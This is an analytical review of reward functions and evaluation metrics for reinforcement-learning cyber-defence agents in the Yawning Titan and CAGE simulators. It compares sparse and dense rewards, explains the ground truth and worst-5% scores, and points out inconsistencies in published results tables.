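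The remaining penalty is for using Restore, and it equals the penalty for a user machine staying compromised for ten steps. Bates and colleagues hypothesise that this biases agents toward restoring only enterprise and operational machines. Agents trained on the standard reward do restore mostly enterprise hosts, while agents trained on two of the sparse rewards restore mostly user machines. But the sparse rewards removed all of the standard reward's penalties at once, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the Restore penalty from that of the tenfold gap between the penalties for user machines and servers. An experiment that changed only the Restore penalty could isolate its effect.

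The penalty for resetting a machine represents the disruption to ordinary users, as Bates and colleagues note in their 2023 paper. But the penalty is the same for every machine, and resetting the server that runs a factory presumably disrupts more work than resetting one person's laptop.

### What happened when researchers changed the prices

The 2023 paper comes closest to a direct test. Bates and colleagues retrained the agent design that won the CAGE 2 competition with altered penalties, 15 times for each penalty setting and attacker. They scored all the agents on the original reward, so the altered penalties did not change how the agents were scored. The table shows average scores over 100 steps, where numbers closer to zero are better.

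| Penalties during training | Score against B-line | Score against Meander |
|---|---|---|
| Original (0.1, 1 and 10) | −16.0 | −17.0 |
| All divided by 10 | −15.9 | −43.7 |
| All multiplied by 10 | −16.1 | −17.2 |
| 0.1 unchanged, 1 and 10 multiplied by 10 | −15.7 | −42.2 |

Against B-line, none of the changes made a statistically significant difference. Against Meander, two of the three made the defender far worse.

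The last row can't show that the altered penalty ratios caused the collapse, because agents trained with all penalties divided by 10 did just as badly. Dividing every penalty by the same number leaves the ratios and the best policy unchanged, so the size of the numbers alone can cause a collapse this large. Bates and colleagues attribute the slow learning in that case to a reward signal that was too faint. The altered ratios could still have contributed to the result in the last row. If the Restore penalty rose from 1 to 10 along with the other penalties of that size, an agent would need 100 clean steps, the whole episode, to make up for restoring a user machine. An agent that gave up on user machines for this reason would do worst against an attacker that collects them, as Meander does.

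Another experiment rewarded the agent for quiet steps by replacing every reward of zero with +0.1 or +1. Neither value significantly improved the defender's performance against B-line. Against Meander, +0.1 made no difference and +1 made the defender slightly worse. The agents did not learn to exploit the added reward, for example by avoiding scans that might reveal an intruder.

### An unlisted charge in CAGE 4

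A penalty can also mislead people who use the reward as a score. The clearest evidence comes from CAGE 4, a later competition in the same series, in which a team of five agents defends a larger organisation for 500 steps. Its README, *cage challenge 4*, describes four linked networks divided into security zones, most with several servers and user machines. The reward deducts points when simulated users lose work or can't reach services, and when the attacker completes an Impact. In their November 2026 audit, Rice and colleagues found that the simulator also deducts one point for every Restore, although the README's reward tables don't list this penalty. A bug report and a paper on one of the competing defenders had already mentioned that Restore is penalised.

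Rice and colleagues measured how much the penalty contributes to the scores of KEEP and H-MARL Expert, the two defenders that other researchers use as baselines because their code and trained policies are public.

| Points lost per episode | KEEP | H-MARL Expert | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore charge | 77.5 | 37.2 | 40.3 |
| Everything else | 109.9 | 99.2 | 10.6 |
| Total | 187.3 | 136.4 | 50.9 |

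The charge makes up 41.4% of KEEP's loss and about four fifths of the gap between the two defenders. Rice and colleagues describe this as an accounting split. It shows where KEEP lost points, but not why it restores machines twice as often, or whether it would have lost more elsewhere had it restored fewer. The share also depends on the attacker. Against a more aggressive attacker that concentrates on Impact, KEEP's total loss is about six times as large, and the charge accounts for 6.6% of it.

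The penalty for Restore can determine whether a set of actions raises or lowers the score. Rice and colleagues added a simple supervisor to each defender. It could see which machines the attacker actually held and ordered Restores on them, with at least 32 steps between orders to the same agent. With the supervisor, KEEP scored 12.8 points worse, although the 95% interval (−27.1 to +1.3) includes zero. When the same episodes are scored without the Restore penalty, KEEP does 24.0 points better with the supervisor, with an interval of 10.7 to 37.4. The reversal is statistically clearer for H-MARL Expert, which scored 24.3 points worse with the penalty and 21.7 better without it, and neither interval includes zero.

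Some of the penalties in these episodes were for Restore orders that were never carried out. A Restore in CAGE 4 takes five steps, and the simulator discards any new order to an agent that is still busy, but it deducts the point for a discarded Restore anyway. Rice and colleagues isolated this effect by switching off the part of H-MARL Expert that makes its agents wait while they are busy. The agents carried out the same actions at every step in all 100 test episodes, but the average score fell from −136.4 to −282.4. The discarded Restores accounted for the entire drop. Random variation between runs, which often complicates comparisons of CAGE 4 scores, can't explain the difference because the actions were identical.

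These results show that a penalty can distort an agent's score, but they don't show that it distorts training. Rice and colleagues trained KEEP from scratch with and without its own check for busy agents, using four pairs of runs. The version without the check, which was penalised for discarded Restores, was ahead after 100 updates in every pair and behind from 200 updates until the comparison ended at 400. But removing the check also changed which steps the agent learned from and how the algorithm credited rewards to earlier actions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the penalty from the effects of these changes. Isolating it would require training the same defender with and without the penalty and changing nothing else.

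## How can agents trained on different rewards be compared?

Bates and colleagues trained defenders in Yawning Titan on the two dense rewards, CDN and DN, and on three sparse ones. The sparse positive reward (SP) is +1 for every step that ends with a clean network. The sparse negative reward (SN) is −1 for every step that ends with all nodes compromised, and SPN combines the two. Returns from agents trained on different rewards aren't comparable. The table shows the undiscounted returns of two imaginary defenders over 100 steps on a ten-node network.

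| Reward | Network always clean | Attacker always holds nine of ten nodes |
|---|---|---|
| SP | 100 | 0 |
| SN | 0 | 0 |
| SPN | 100 | 0 |
| DN | 0 | −900 |

Under SN, a defender that loses nine nodes out of ten gets the same maximum return as one that loses none. In one set-up, trained SN agents had an average return of −0.1, almost the maximum, while the attacker held about 12 nodes on average across networks of 2 to 50 nodes.

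Equally good defenders can get different returns even under the same reward. Suppose a defender restores the attacker's entry node after every attack. If the attacker moves first in each step, every step ends clean and the SP return is 100. If the defender moves first, the attacker has the last move. It attacks on 90% of steps, so only about ten steps end clean and the SP return is about 10.

Bates and colleagues also cite a poor correlation between their agents' returns and the number of nodes lost, but this evidence is weaker than the argument from the definitions. They report that DN agents facing an attacker that moves first averaged 3.2 compromised nodes and a return of −646.9. With 3.2 nodes compromised, a DN return over 100 steps can't fall below −320, so the two figures can't describe the same episodes. The returns may come from training, when the agents were still exploring.

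Researchers can also compare reward functions directly, without training agents. Subtracting one reward's values from another's is not enough because, as *STARC* (2023) explains, two rewards can differ greatly in size yet rank all policies identically, or differ slightly yet rank them in opposite orders. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) proposes a distance that ignores positive rescaling and potential-based shaping. Such a distance can show whether two rewards favour the same behaviour, but not whether an agent will learn it. To find that out, researchers have to train agents and test them on a common measure, although *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) warns that this makes it hard to tell faults in the reward from faults in the learning algorithm.

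### The ground truth score

Bates and colleagues' common measure is the ground truth score. The simulator counts the compromised nodes twice in each step, once after the first side has moved and once after both have moved, and the score for the step is the larger count:

score = max(compromised during the step, compromised at its end)

In their example, the attacker takes a third node and the defender then restores one, so the score is max(3, 2) = 3. A reward calculated at the end of the step would register only two. Averaging over all steps gives the agent's score, and lower is better. (Bates and colleagues printed the same scores with a minus sign in their 2025 paper.)

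The extra count matters because an end-of-step reward can't reflect a compromise that the defender repairs within the step. Suppose the network is clean, the attacker takes a node and the defender immediately restores it. SP gives +1 and DN deducts nothing, as if the attacker had stayed idle. The agent's end-of-step observation doesn't show the intrusion either. On a real network, the intruder might have copied files in that time.

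### The best attainable scores in Yawning Titan

In Yawning Titan, the attacker attacks on 90% of steps and never fails. If it moves first, even a perfect defender can't stop it from taking the entry node and can only restore the node afterwards. The larger count is then 1 on 90% of steps and 0 on the rest, so a perfect defender's average score is 0.9.

If the defender moves first and has no decoys, the best score is still 0.9. The defender can clear the node that was compromised in the previous step, but the attacker then retakes it with 90% probability. A decoy placed before the attack makes the attack fail, so a defender that moves first and places a decoy at the right moment in every step can keep the network clean, for a score of 0. When the attacker moves first, Bates and colleagues put the best score at 0.9 even with decoys, which implies that a decoy doesn't protect a node into the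 next step.

They also tested an order they call random, although only the starting order is random. The order then alternates from step to step, so each side regularly moves twice in a row. They give no best score for this order, but it is easy to derive for agents without decoys. When the attacker moves last in a step, it takes 0.9 nodes on average. It then moves first in the next step, before the defender can respond, which brings the average to 1.8. The defender then has two moves in a row and can restore both nodes. The score therefore alternates between 0.9 and 1.8 and averages 1.35. The lowest score any agent without decoys reached on the ten-node network was 1.34, which matches the derived average apart from sampling noise.

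These figures make other scores easier to interpret. Suppose the attacker moves first and the defender gives up the entry node for good but restores the next node after every attack. The attacker then always holds the entry node and briefly holds the next one on 90% of steps, so the score is 1.9.

The example also shows that including repaired compromises hardly changes the ranking of defenders in Yawning Titan. When the attacker moves first and there are no decoys, each attack adds 0.9 nodes on average to the number left from the previous step. For every defender that still has nodes to lose, the score is therefore the average end-of-step count plus about 0.9. When the defender moves first, the attacker's move can only raise the count, so the score equals the end-of-step count. Including repaired compromises could change the ranking in a simulator where some defenders prevent attacks and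 others repair the damage, since both kinds would end their steps with a clean network.

Bates and colleagues don't give a best attainable score for MiniCAGE, so the ground truth score can rank agents there but can't show how far the best agent falls short of perfect.

### Measuring the worst cases

Suppose two agents each play 100 test episodes, or rollouts. One averages 1.0 compromised host in every rollout. The other averages 0.8 in 95 rollouts and 4.8 in the remaining five. Both average 1.0 overall, but an organisation would have good reason to prefer the steadier agent.

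Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure borrowed from finance, separates them. For a score X where high numbers are bad, let q be the threshold that marks off the worst 5% of rollouts. Then

CVaR = E[X | X ≥ q]

which is the average score within that worst 5%. It is 1.0 for the steady agent and 4.8 for the other. The threshold q on its own is the value at risk. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) describes value at risk as the smallest loss among the worst cases and CVaR as the expected loss among them. If the five bad rollouts had scored 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10, the value at risk would be only 2, while the CVaR would still be 4.8.

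The formula can mislead when many rollouts tie. If three rollouts scored 4.8 and the other 97 scored 0.8, q would be 0.8, every rollout would count as part of the tail, and the formula would give the overall average of 0.92. Averaging the five worst rollouts would give 3.2.

Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, proposed applying CVaR to repeated rollouts of a trained policy. They used the lower tail of returns because low returns are bad. Bates and colleagues use the upper tail of the ground truth score. They label the result "upper RF", for risk across fixed-policy rollouts, but "worst-5% score" is a plainer name.

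Even a perfect defender has a worst-5% score above its average. If the attacker moves first, a perfect defender's score in an episode is the share of steps on which the attacker attacked. That share averages 0.90 overall and about 0.96 in the worst 5% of 100-step episodes, and Bates and colleagues report 0.96 for their optimal agents. In this set-up, a gap of 0.06 between the average and worst-5% scores therefore doesn't indicate a weak policy.

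The worst-5% score leaves out two risks. It describes policies that have already been trained, so it doesn't directly measure the chance that a training run produces a bad one. Chan and colleagues measure that risk separately, using CVaR across training runs, which Bates and colleagues don't report. The score also assumes that bad rollouts occur by chance. If an attacker learned what triggers the five bad rollouts in the example, it could cause them every time, and the defender's average would rise from 1.0 to 4.8.

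### Measuring the reliability of training

Bates and colleagues adapt two more measures from Chan and colleagues. One is dispersion across time (DT), which describes how smoothly an agent improves during one training run. DT is the interquartile range, or the width of the middle half, of the changes in reward between tests. Using changes means that steady improvement doesn't count as instability. For example, an agent that earns 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 in six tests during training improves by 2 each time, so its DT is 0. A more erratic agent that earns 0, 6, 2, 10, 8 and 10 has changes of 6, −4, 8, −2 and 2, so its DT is 8. In practice, researchers calculate DT within a window that slides along the training curve and average the results.

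Dispersion across runs (DR) measures how much the result depends on luck in training. The researcher trains the same design several times from different random starting points and takes the interquartile range of the returns. A large value means a team would have to train many agents to find a good one.

An algorithm that performs well on average can still score poorly on these measures. Chan and colleagues compared five algorithms on simulated movement tasks, and the two with the best median performance did relatively poorly on every measure of reliability after training.

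The two measures are hard to compare across different rewards because both are calculated from each agent's own return. Multiplying a reward by ten multiplies its DT by ten, even if the agent behaves identically. On a 50-node network, an SP return can range from 0 to 100 and a DN return from −5,000 to 0, so the same instability in behaviour could look much larger under DN. Chan and colleagues advise dividing by the range of performance for this reason, but Bates and colleagues describe no such correction for DT. A low DT can also mean that the agent has stopped learning. For example, an SN agent that always loses nine nodes out of ten has a flat curve at zero.

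Bates and colleagues do correct DR, by taking each run's average return over the last 20% of training, subtracting the mean μ and dividing by σ before calculating the interquartile range. If σ is the standard deviation across the same runs, as the notation suggests, the correction removes what DR is supposed to measure. Five runs that end at 98, 99, 100, 101 and 102 get the same value as five that end at 60, 80, 100, 120 and 140. The corrected measure can show whether most runs cluster together with a few outliers, but not how far apart they are. Calculating both measures from the ground truth score during training would avoid these problems, because every agent's score would be in the same unit.

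### Is the ground truth score a fair yardstick?

Choosing a measure of performance means choosing a goal. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) points out that different measures typically rank policies differently and have different best policies. Under the ground truth score, the goal is to keep the number of compromised hosts low, and every host has the same weight.

The ground truth score counts every compromised node equally, which does little harm in Yawning Titan, where the nodes are interchangeable, but matters a great deal in CAGE 2. A compromised user machine adds 1 to the score for that step, and so does the operational server, even while the attacker is disrupting the factory. The standard CAGE 2 reward deducts 0.1 for the user machine and 11 for the disrupted server. An agent trained on the standard reward may therefore sensibly give up several user machines to protect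 the server, which worsens its ground truth score.

Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis's ground truth score also ignores the disruption that the defender causes. In Yawning Titan, a defender that restores a node on every step can reach the best possible score, however much work it interrupts. *SoK* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026), a review of 66 papers on reinforcement learning in security, gives a similar example of a defender that earns a high reward by locking every account. Researchers therefore need to report how often an agent uses each action as well as its score.

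Cadet, Boboila and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense*, built a measure that does distinguish between machines. It counts the steps on which the attacker disrupts each critical server, and multiplies each count by what the disruption costs in confidentiality, integrity and availability:

resilience drop = Σ wᵢ × Nⱼ × cost(i, j)

Here Nⱼ is the number of steps on which the attacker disrupted server j, and wᵢ is the weight the operator gives to goal i. Suppose the weights are 0.5 for availability, 0.3 for confidentiality and 0.2 for integrity, and a disrupted database scores 1 for lost availability, 1 for lost confidentiality and 0 for lost integrity. Each step on which the database is disrupted then adds 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 to the total. This measure reflects an organisation's priorities better than a plain count of disrupted steps, but someone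 has to set the weights and scores by hand, and they can be as arbitrary as the penalties in a dense reward.

A small change to such a measure can also bring back the problem of the cleaning bonus. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) inverts Cadet and colleagues' count to measure damage prevented. The defender earns credit for blocking an attack on a critical server or restoring one after a compromise, but none for a server the attacker never touches. A defender could therefore raise its score by letting the attacker in and cleaning up afterwards, which would not work with a plain count of compromised hosts.

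Calculating the score also requires the network's true state, which is only available in a simulator, so Bates and colleagues recommend using it to design and test agents rather than to monitor deployed ones.

A more serious objection is that the score may favour the sparse positive (SP) reward. SP rewards the agent when no host is compromised, which is also when the end-of-step count is at its best. If SP agents score better, it might simply be because they trained on something close to the test.

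But DN is even closer to the ground truth score, because unlike SP it counts how many nodes are lost. When the defender moves first, an agent's undiscounted DN return over 100 steps is exactly −100 times its ground truth score. When the attacker moves first and there are no decoys, the two differ only by a nearly constant 0.9 per step. So if DN agents still score worse than SP agents in Yawning Titan, the choice of score can't explain it.

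This reply doesn't apply to the more complex dense rewards. An agent that avoids actions because CDN penalises them gets no credit for this in the ground truth score. The mismatch between reward and score is larger in CAGE 2, so a comparison there needs at least one more measure, such as how often the attacker disrupts the operational server.

### How much of a score is chance?

A fair measure can still give a misleading result if researchers take too few samples. For each observation, many trained policies assign a probability to every action and draw one at random, so the same defender can do well or badly against the same attack.

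To measure the size of this effect in CAGE 4, Rice and colleagues ran the KEEP defender four times on the same 100 scenarios, changing only the random numbers behind its choice of actions. Those choices, and the attackers' and users' responses to them, accounted for 88.9% of the variance in score between episodes (95% interval 71.6% to 99.8%). The difficulty of the scenario accounted for the rest. Excluding the five most variable episodes lowers the 88.9% to 72.0%.

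KEEP's average score over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 6.3 points. The top two entries on the competition's leaderboard are 4.65 points apart, so if their scores are as noisy as KEEP's, their ranking could be due to chance. Two of the four identical KEEP runs differed by 14.9 points. Removing the randomness in how an agent picks actions changes the policy being measured. When Rice and colleagues made KEEP always take its most probable action, its average score fell from −187 to −552.

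Scores also vary between training runs. Rice and colleagues retrained KEEP from three random starting points, using a repaired version of its published training code, and the agents' average scores ranged from −317 to −190. They would have missed this spread if they had trained only one agent, however many episodes they tested it on.

Bates and colleagues trained 25 agents for each combination of reward and set-up and tested each agent for 1,000 episodes. If their results were as noisy as KEEP's, 1,000 episodes would cut the standard error for a single agent from 6.3 points to about 2. But each average covers only 25 independent training runs, despite including 25,000 episodes, so a few failed runs can shift it considerably.

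## What happened when the same defender was trained on sparse and on dense rewards?

In Yawning Titan, agents trained on either of the sparse rewards that credit a clean network, SP and SPN, usually lost far fewer nodes than agents trained on dense rewards. Most of the exceptions concern SP. Bates and colleagues first reported the pattern in 2025, when they compared SP, SN and DN using PPO and two action orders. Their 2026 paper added SPN, CDN, a third action order and a second algorithm, DQN.

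### The five rewards

The table shows what each reward gives at the end of a step on a ten-node network.

| Reward | No node compromised | One compromised | Three compromised | All ten compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive (SP) | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sparse negative (SN) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Sparse positive-negative (SPN) | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Dense negative (DN) | 0 | −1 | −3 | −10 |
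| Complex dense negative (CDN), before action penalties | 0 | −1 | −3 | −10 |

CDN also penalises restoring a node and placing a decoy. Its penalty for doing nothing should never apply, because the agents in these experiments have no do-nothing action. Their idle option is a scan, which carries no penalty.

The DN dense reward has no action penalties and treats all nodes alike, so it adds only information about how many nodes the attacker holds to SP. If DN agents defend poorly, badly chosen action penalties can't be the reason.

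### How the experiments worked

Bates and colleagues used networks of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 nodes. They ran each size with the attacker moving first, with the defender moving first and with the order they call random, and they trained agents with and without the option of placing decoys. With five rewards, that makes 150 combinations for PPO. They trained 25 agents for each combination, or 3,750 in all, and tested every agent for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. In the 2025 experiments, training lasted between 1 and 2.5 million steps, depending on network size. The DQN agents could always place decoys.

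Within each combination of network, action order, action set and algorithm, only the reward differed. All the PPO agents used the same small neural network, with two hidden layers of 64 units, and the same learning settings. It is therefore reasonable to attribute differences in score to the reward, though identical settings may not suit every reward equally well. On the largest network, DN can deduct 50 in one step, while SP never gives more than 1, and the team's 2023 experiments in CAGE 2 showed that the size of the rewards alone can ruin a defender's performance.

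The two papers report the same scores, to two decimal places, for the SP, SN and DN agents in the set-ups they share. The 2026 paper evidently reuses the 2025 runs, so the two papers are not independent evidence for the result.

### The overall scores

The following table gives the PPO results with decoys, averaged over all five network sizes and all three action orders. Lower scores are better.

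| Reward | Average ground truth score | 95% interval | Worst-5% score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPN | 2.00 | 1.38 to 2.63 | 2.16 |
| SP | 2.69 | 2.02 to 3.36 | 2.87 |
| CDN | 6.21 | 5.10 to 7.32 | 6.52 |
| DN | 6.29 | 5.14 to 7.44 | 6.60 |
| SN | 10.29 | 9.10 to 11.47 | 10.90 |

The five networks average 17.4 nodes, so the attacker held about 11% of the nodes against SPN agents, 36% against DN agents and 59% against SN agents. The intervals for SP and SPN overlap, but neither overlaps the intervals for the dense rewards. CDN and DN had nearly the same results, so the action penalties in CDN made no visible difference overall.

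Sparseness alone is not an advantage. SN is as sparse as SP but penalises only the loss of the whole network, and it came last by a wide margin.

The worst-5% scores rank the rewards in the same order as the averages, so an organisation choosing between these agents would make the same choice from the averages alone. For every reward, the worst-5% score is only 5% to 8% higher than the average. In this simulator, densely rewarded agents do worse in bad episodes because they also do worse in ordinary ones, rather than because their worst episodes are unusually bad.

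Without decoys, SPN agents scored 1.97 on average, about the same as with decoys. SP agents got worse, averaging 4.58, while DN and CDN agents averaged 5.84 and 6.03. SP still scored better than DN, but their published intervals overlap. The worst-5% scores were 2.42 for SPN, 4.88 for SP, 6.16 for DN and 6.37 for CDN.

A few hard cases largely determine these averages. The largest network has the most influence because it has 50 nodes to lose, while the smallest has two. Two thirds of SP's overall score of 2.69 comes from one of the 15 set-ups behind it, the 50-node network with random action order. The separate results are therefore more informative than the averages.

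### How the gap grows with the network

On the smallest network, the choice of reward hardly matters. The table shows average scores for PPO agents with decoys, combining the three action orders. It leaves out CDN because one of its published values is impossible.

| Reward | 2 nodes | 5 nodes | 10 nodes | 20 nodes | 50 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPN | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 6.58 |
| SP | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 1.87 | 9.75 |
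| DN | 0.98 | 1.28 | 3.21 | 8.19 | 17.78 |
| SN | 1.19 | 3.59 | 7.47 | 12.43 | 26.76 |

DN agents lost an average of 0.06 more nodes than SPN agents on the two-node network and 11.2 more on the 50-node one. DN agents lost between a quarter and a half of all nodes at every network size. On networks of up to 20 nodes, SPN agents lost fewer than one node on average, so they were holding the attacker at or near its entry point.

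The clearest comparison is on the 50-node network with the attacker moving first, where a perfect defender scores 0.90. All 25 SP agents and all 25 SPN agents reached that score, but none of the DN or CDN agents did. The DN agents averaged 12.53 and the CDN agents 10.05. The best agent under either reward scored 1.89, almost exactly what a defender would score if it permanently gave up the entry node and restored the next node after every attack.

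If the defender moves first and can place decoys, a perfect score is 0. On the 50-node network, 23 of the 25 SP agents and 24 of the 25 SPN agents achieved it, and again no densely rewarded agent did. The average score was 8.42 for DN, 6.71 for CDN, 1.36 for SP and 0.81 for SPN. Since the other SP and SPN agents all scored 0, the two failed SP agents must have lost about 17 nodes each and the failed SPN agent about 20. Failures under a sparse reward were rare in this set-up, but they were worse than the typical result under a dense one.

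Some densely rewarded agents did worse when they could also use decoys, which are useless when the attacker moves first. On the 50-node network without decoys, DN agents averaged 7.68 and two of the 25 were optimal, while CDN agents averaged 6.36 and four were optimal. With decoys, the averages rose to 12.53 and 10.05, and none of these agents was optimal. SP and SPN agents scored 0.90 with or without decoys.

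### Random action order

Bates and colleagues consider random order the most realistic setting, because a real defender can't know when an intruder will act. In random order, each side regularly moves twice in a row. The next table gives scores with decoys, averaged over all network sizes, for both training algorithms.

| Reward | PPO, attacker first | PPO, defender first | PPO, random | DQN, attacker first | DQN, defender first | DQN, random |
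|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPN | 0.90 | 0.61 | 4.50 | 0.90 | 1.25 | 1.23 |
| SP | 0.90 | 0.27 | 6.91 | 0.90 | 2.12 | 1.42 |
| DN | 4.13 | 2.98 | 11.75 | 1.31 | 0.77 | 9.30 |
| SN | 9.31 | 9.01 | 12.54 | 5.82 | 2.68 | 9.44 |

With PPO, the agents trained on each reward did worst under random order. Their worst-5% scores also rose, to 4.89 for SPN, 7.38 for SP and 12.42 for DN.

The sparsely rewarded agents performed well until the network became large. On the ten-node network without decoys, SP and SPN agents averaged 1.35, the best attainable score for that order, while DN agents averaged 6.85. On the 50-node network with decoys, the averages were 18.04 for SPN, 26.98 for SP and 32.39 for DN, all of which would be poor results for a real defender.

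Those last averages combine very different outcomes. The best SP agent and the best SPN agent both scored 0.94, so PPO can find good policies for this set-up. The best of the 25 DN agents scored 27.67. As a rough guide, if each sparsely rewarded agent did either as well as the best one or as badly as the average DN agent, SP's average would correspond to about four successes in 25 and SPN's to about eleven. A team that trained a single SP agent for this network would probably get a bad one. Training 25 agents and keeping the best would work very well with SP or SPN but badly with DN.

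The damage from random order depends on the algorithm. SP and SPN agents trained with DQN scored 1.42 and 1.23 under random order, no worse than when the defender moved first. The performance of DN agents still collapsed, with a score of 9.30.

### When the dense reward did better

In several set-ups in Bates and colleagues' tables, DN agents beat SP agents, and in some of the DQN results they also beat SPN agents. Yet according to a lay summary published with the 2026 paper, the simplest sparse rewards "consistently" produce better agents.

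| Set-up | DN | SP | SPN |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no decoys, defender first, 10 nodes | 1.76 | 3.91 | 0.90 |
| PPO, no decoys, defender first, 50 nodes | 8.30 | 12.68 | 1.43 (corrected) |
| PPO, no decoys, random order, 50 nodes | 29.40 | 30.86 | 13.57 |
| DQN, decoys, defender first, all sizes | 0.77 | 2.12 | 1.25 |

The first two rows fit a pattern already seen in 2025. When the defender moves first and has no decoys, SP agents do slightly better than DN agents on networks of two and five nodes, but worse from ten nodes upward. On the 20-node network, SP agents score 6.98 and DN agents 2.88, where lower is better. SP rarely gives any reward in this set-up because the attacker has the last move. But after Bates and colleagues changed PPO's internal set-up and retuned it, all 25 SP agents reached the best score of 0.90 on the ten-node network.

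In the third row, both DN and SP failed. The attacker held more than half of the network on average, and even the best of 25 agents lost more than 24 nodes under either reward. The difference of 1.5 nodes has little practical meaning.

The DQN result is a more serious challenge to the general claim. DN agents had the lowest average there and also the lowest worst-5% score, at 0.96 against 2.06 for SPN and 4.52 for SP. By the measure Bates and colleagues use for risk, the dense reward produced the safer defenders. The published confidence limits are wide enough for chance to explain the difference, but they aren't evidence for the sparse rewards either. DN agents trained with DQN also did slightly better on the two-node network, with 0.69 against 0.71 for SP and 0.72 for SPN, averaged over the three action orders.

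With DQN, the overall advantage of sparse rewards came entirely from random action order. Averaged over the two fixed orders, DN agents scored 1.04, SPN agents 1.08 and SP agents 1.51. Across all orders, DN agents scored worse, at 3.80, against 1.48 for SP and 1.12 for SPN. With PPO, DN agents did far worse than the others under every order. Only the PPO results therefore support the claim that a plain dense reward produces weaker defenders even when the action order is fixed.

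CDN fared differently with DQN. When the attacker moved first, CDN scored 1.27, slightly better than DN's 1.31. When the defender moved first, CDN scored 6.81 and DN scored 0.77, so the action penalties may have mattered in that set-up. On the 50-node network, averaged over the three move orders, CDN agents lost 20.63 nodes, DN agents lost 11.14, and SP and SPN agents lost fewer than three.

SPN performed best overall. With PPO, it beat DN on average at every network size, with and without decoys. SP was better than SPN on small networks with decoys, where some SPN agents converged on an imperfect defence. On the ten-node network with the defender moving first, all 25 SP agents kept the network entirely clean, but only 18 of the 25 SPN agents did.

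### Did the sparse rewards make training more reliable?

In one case in the 2025 paper, agents learned faster with the sparse reward, even though designers choose dense rewards partly to speed up learning. On a five-node network without decoys, where the attacker moved first, SP agents improved more quickly than DN agents and fluctuated less. Their ground truth scores during training showed the same pattern as their returns, so the difference was not just due to the two rewards using different units. However, this result comes from only one small network, where a clean state is easy to reach.

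The two formal measures of reliability give weaker support. For PPO agents with decoys, dispersion across time was about 20 times as high under DN as under SP (0.00233 against 0.00011), but DN's returns also span a much wider range. Dispersion was even lower under SN (0.00009), although its agents performed worst of all.

Dispersion across runs doesn't separate sparse from dense rewards, and the team's rescaling makes it hard to interpret. Dispersion was 0.12 for both SP and DN, 0.19 for SPN and 0.31 for CDN. With DQN, it was between 0.38 and 0.46 for all five rewards.

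The number of optimal agents is better evidence, because it means the same thing under every reward. On 50 nodes with the attacker moving first, all 25 agents trained under SP and all 25 under SPN were optimal, so a team could train one agent and rely on the result. But with the defender moving first and no decoys, only two of the 25 SP agents and three of the 25 SPN agents were optimal on the same size of network, although the SPN agents came close on average.

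### Errors in the published tables

Some of the published scores can't be right. The most obvious errors are CDN's average scores on the five-node network, which the tables give as 8.73 with decoys and 8.03 without, even though an agent can't lose more than five nodes there.

The overall CDN averages appear to be sound. With decoys, the overall score of 6.21 is exactly in the middle of its confidence interval, and it would be consistent with the scores for the other four network sizes if the five-node score were 1.65. Without decoys, the five-node score would have to be 2.33. Both values are plausible, so the errors probably arose when the team compiled the table of scores by network size.

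PPO's CDN scores for separate action orders are also unreliable. With decoys, the reported scores are 5.65, 3.99 and 13.24, which average 7.63 rather than 6.21. Another table lists the random-order score as 17.6, but an agent that had lost every node of every network at every step would score only 17.4.

For SPN agents on the 50-node network, without decoys and with the defender first, the published score is 14.31, which looks like a misplaced decimal point. The average over the three orders is 5.30 and the other two scores are 0.90 and 13.57, so the third must be 3 × 5.30 − 0.90 − 13.57 = 1.43. The printed value would make SPN look worse than DN, which scored 8.30, when it was much better.

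Two of the worst-5% scores for agents without decoys are lower than the corresponding averages. When the defender goes first, SP has an average of 5.11 and a worst-5% score of 4.99, and SN has an average of 9.55 and a worst-5% score of 9.43. Higher scores are worse, so the average of the worst episodes can't be below the average of all episodes.

None of these errors reverses the main finding. For SP, SN and DN, the average scores over network sizes agree with those over action orders, and the DQN averages agree for all five rewards. Comparisons between the sparse rewards and DN are therefore more reliable than those that depend on individual CDN values.

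### Independent checks

As of December 2026, no other team appears to have published a replication of these experiments. The same three researchers wrote both papers. Dstl, the laboratory behind Yawning Titan, funded the 2025 work. Bates and colleagues have released their code, so others could rerun the comparison. The most useful check would be to tune PPO separately for each reward, to see how much of DN's deficit comes from settings that happened to suit the sparse rewards.

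The 2026 paper passed peer review at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences. ICML told its reviewers it would make reviews of accepted papers public, but searches have found none for this paper.

The nearest related work suggests that denser rewards help. *Improving Resilience Against Cyber-attacks via Reward-Shaped Reinforcement Learning* (Dasgupta, 2026) trained defenders on a simulated enterprise network and periodically added information to the reward about which nodes were important and which were compromised. This made the defenders learn faster and defend more effectively. The simulator and rewards differ from those in the Yawning Titan experiments, so the study is not a replication. It also doesn't contradict their results, because its reward tells the agent which nodes matter, and neither SP nor DN does. That information would be worth little in Yawning Titan's line of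 interchangeable nodes.

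## Why did the densely rewarded agents fall short, and when did the sparsely rewarded ones?

In the Yawning Titan experiments, the densely rewarded agents failed to learn the policy that their own reward favoured, which was generally the right one. Bates and colleagues do not calculate the best policy under each reward, but the simulator is simple enough that it can be worked out by hand when the order of moves is fixed.

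### The best policies under DN and CDN

When the attacker moves first, the defender can't see the attack before responding, because it chooses its action from the observation at the end of the previous step. The perfect defence is to restore the entry node on every step, even though the node always looks clean. Every step then ends with a clean network, so DN deducts nothing. Zero is the highest possible DN return, so this policy is the best under DN as well as under SP.

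CDN deducts 0.5 for each Restore and 0.25 for each decoy. The table gives the expected reward for one step on a network that starts the step clean.

| Action | DN | CDN |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the entry node | 0 | −0.5 |
| Scan | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Place a decoy | −0.9 | −1.15 |

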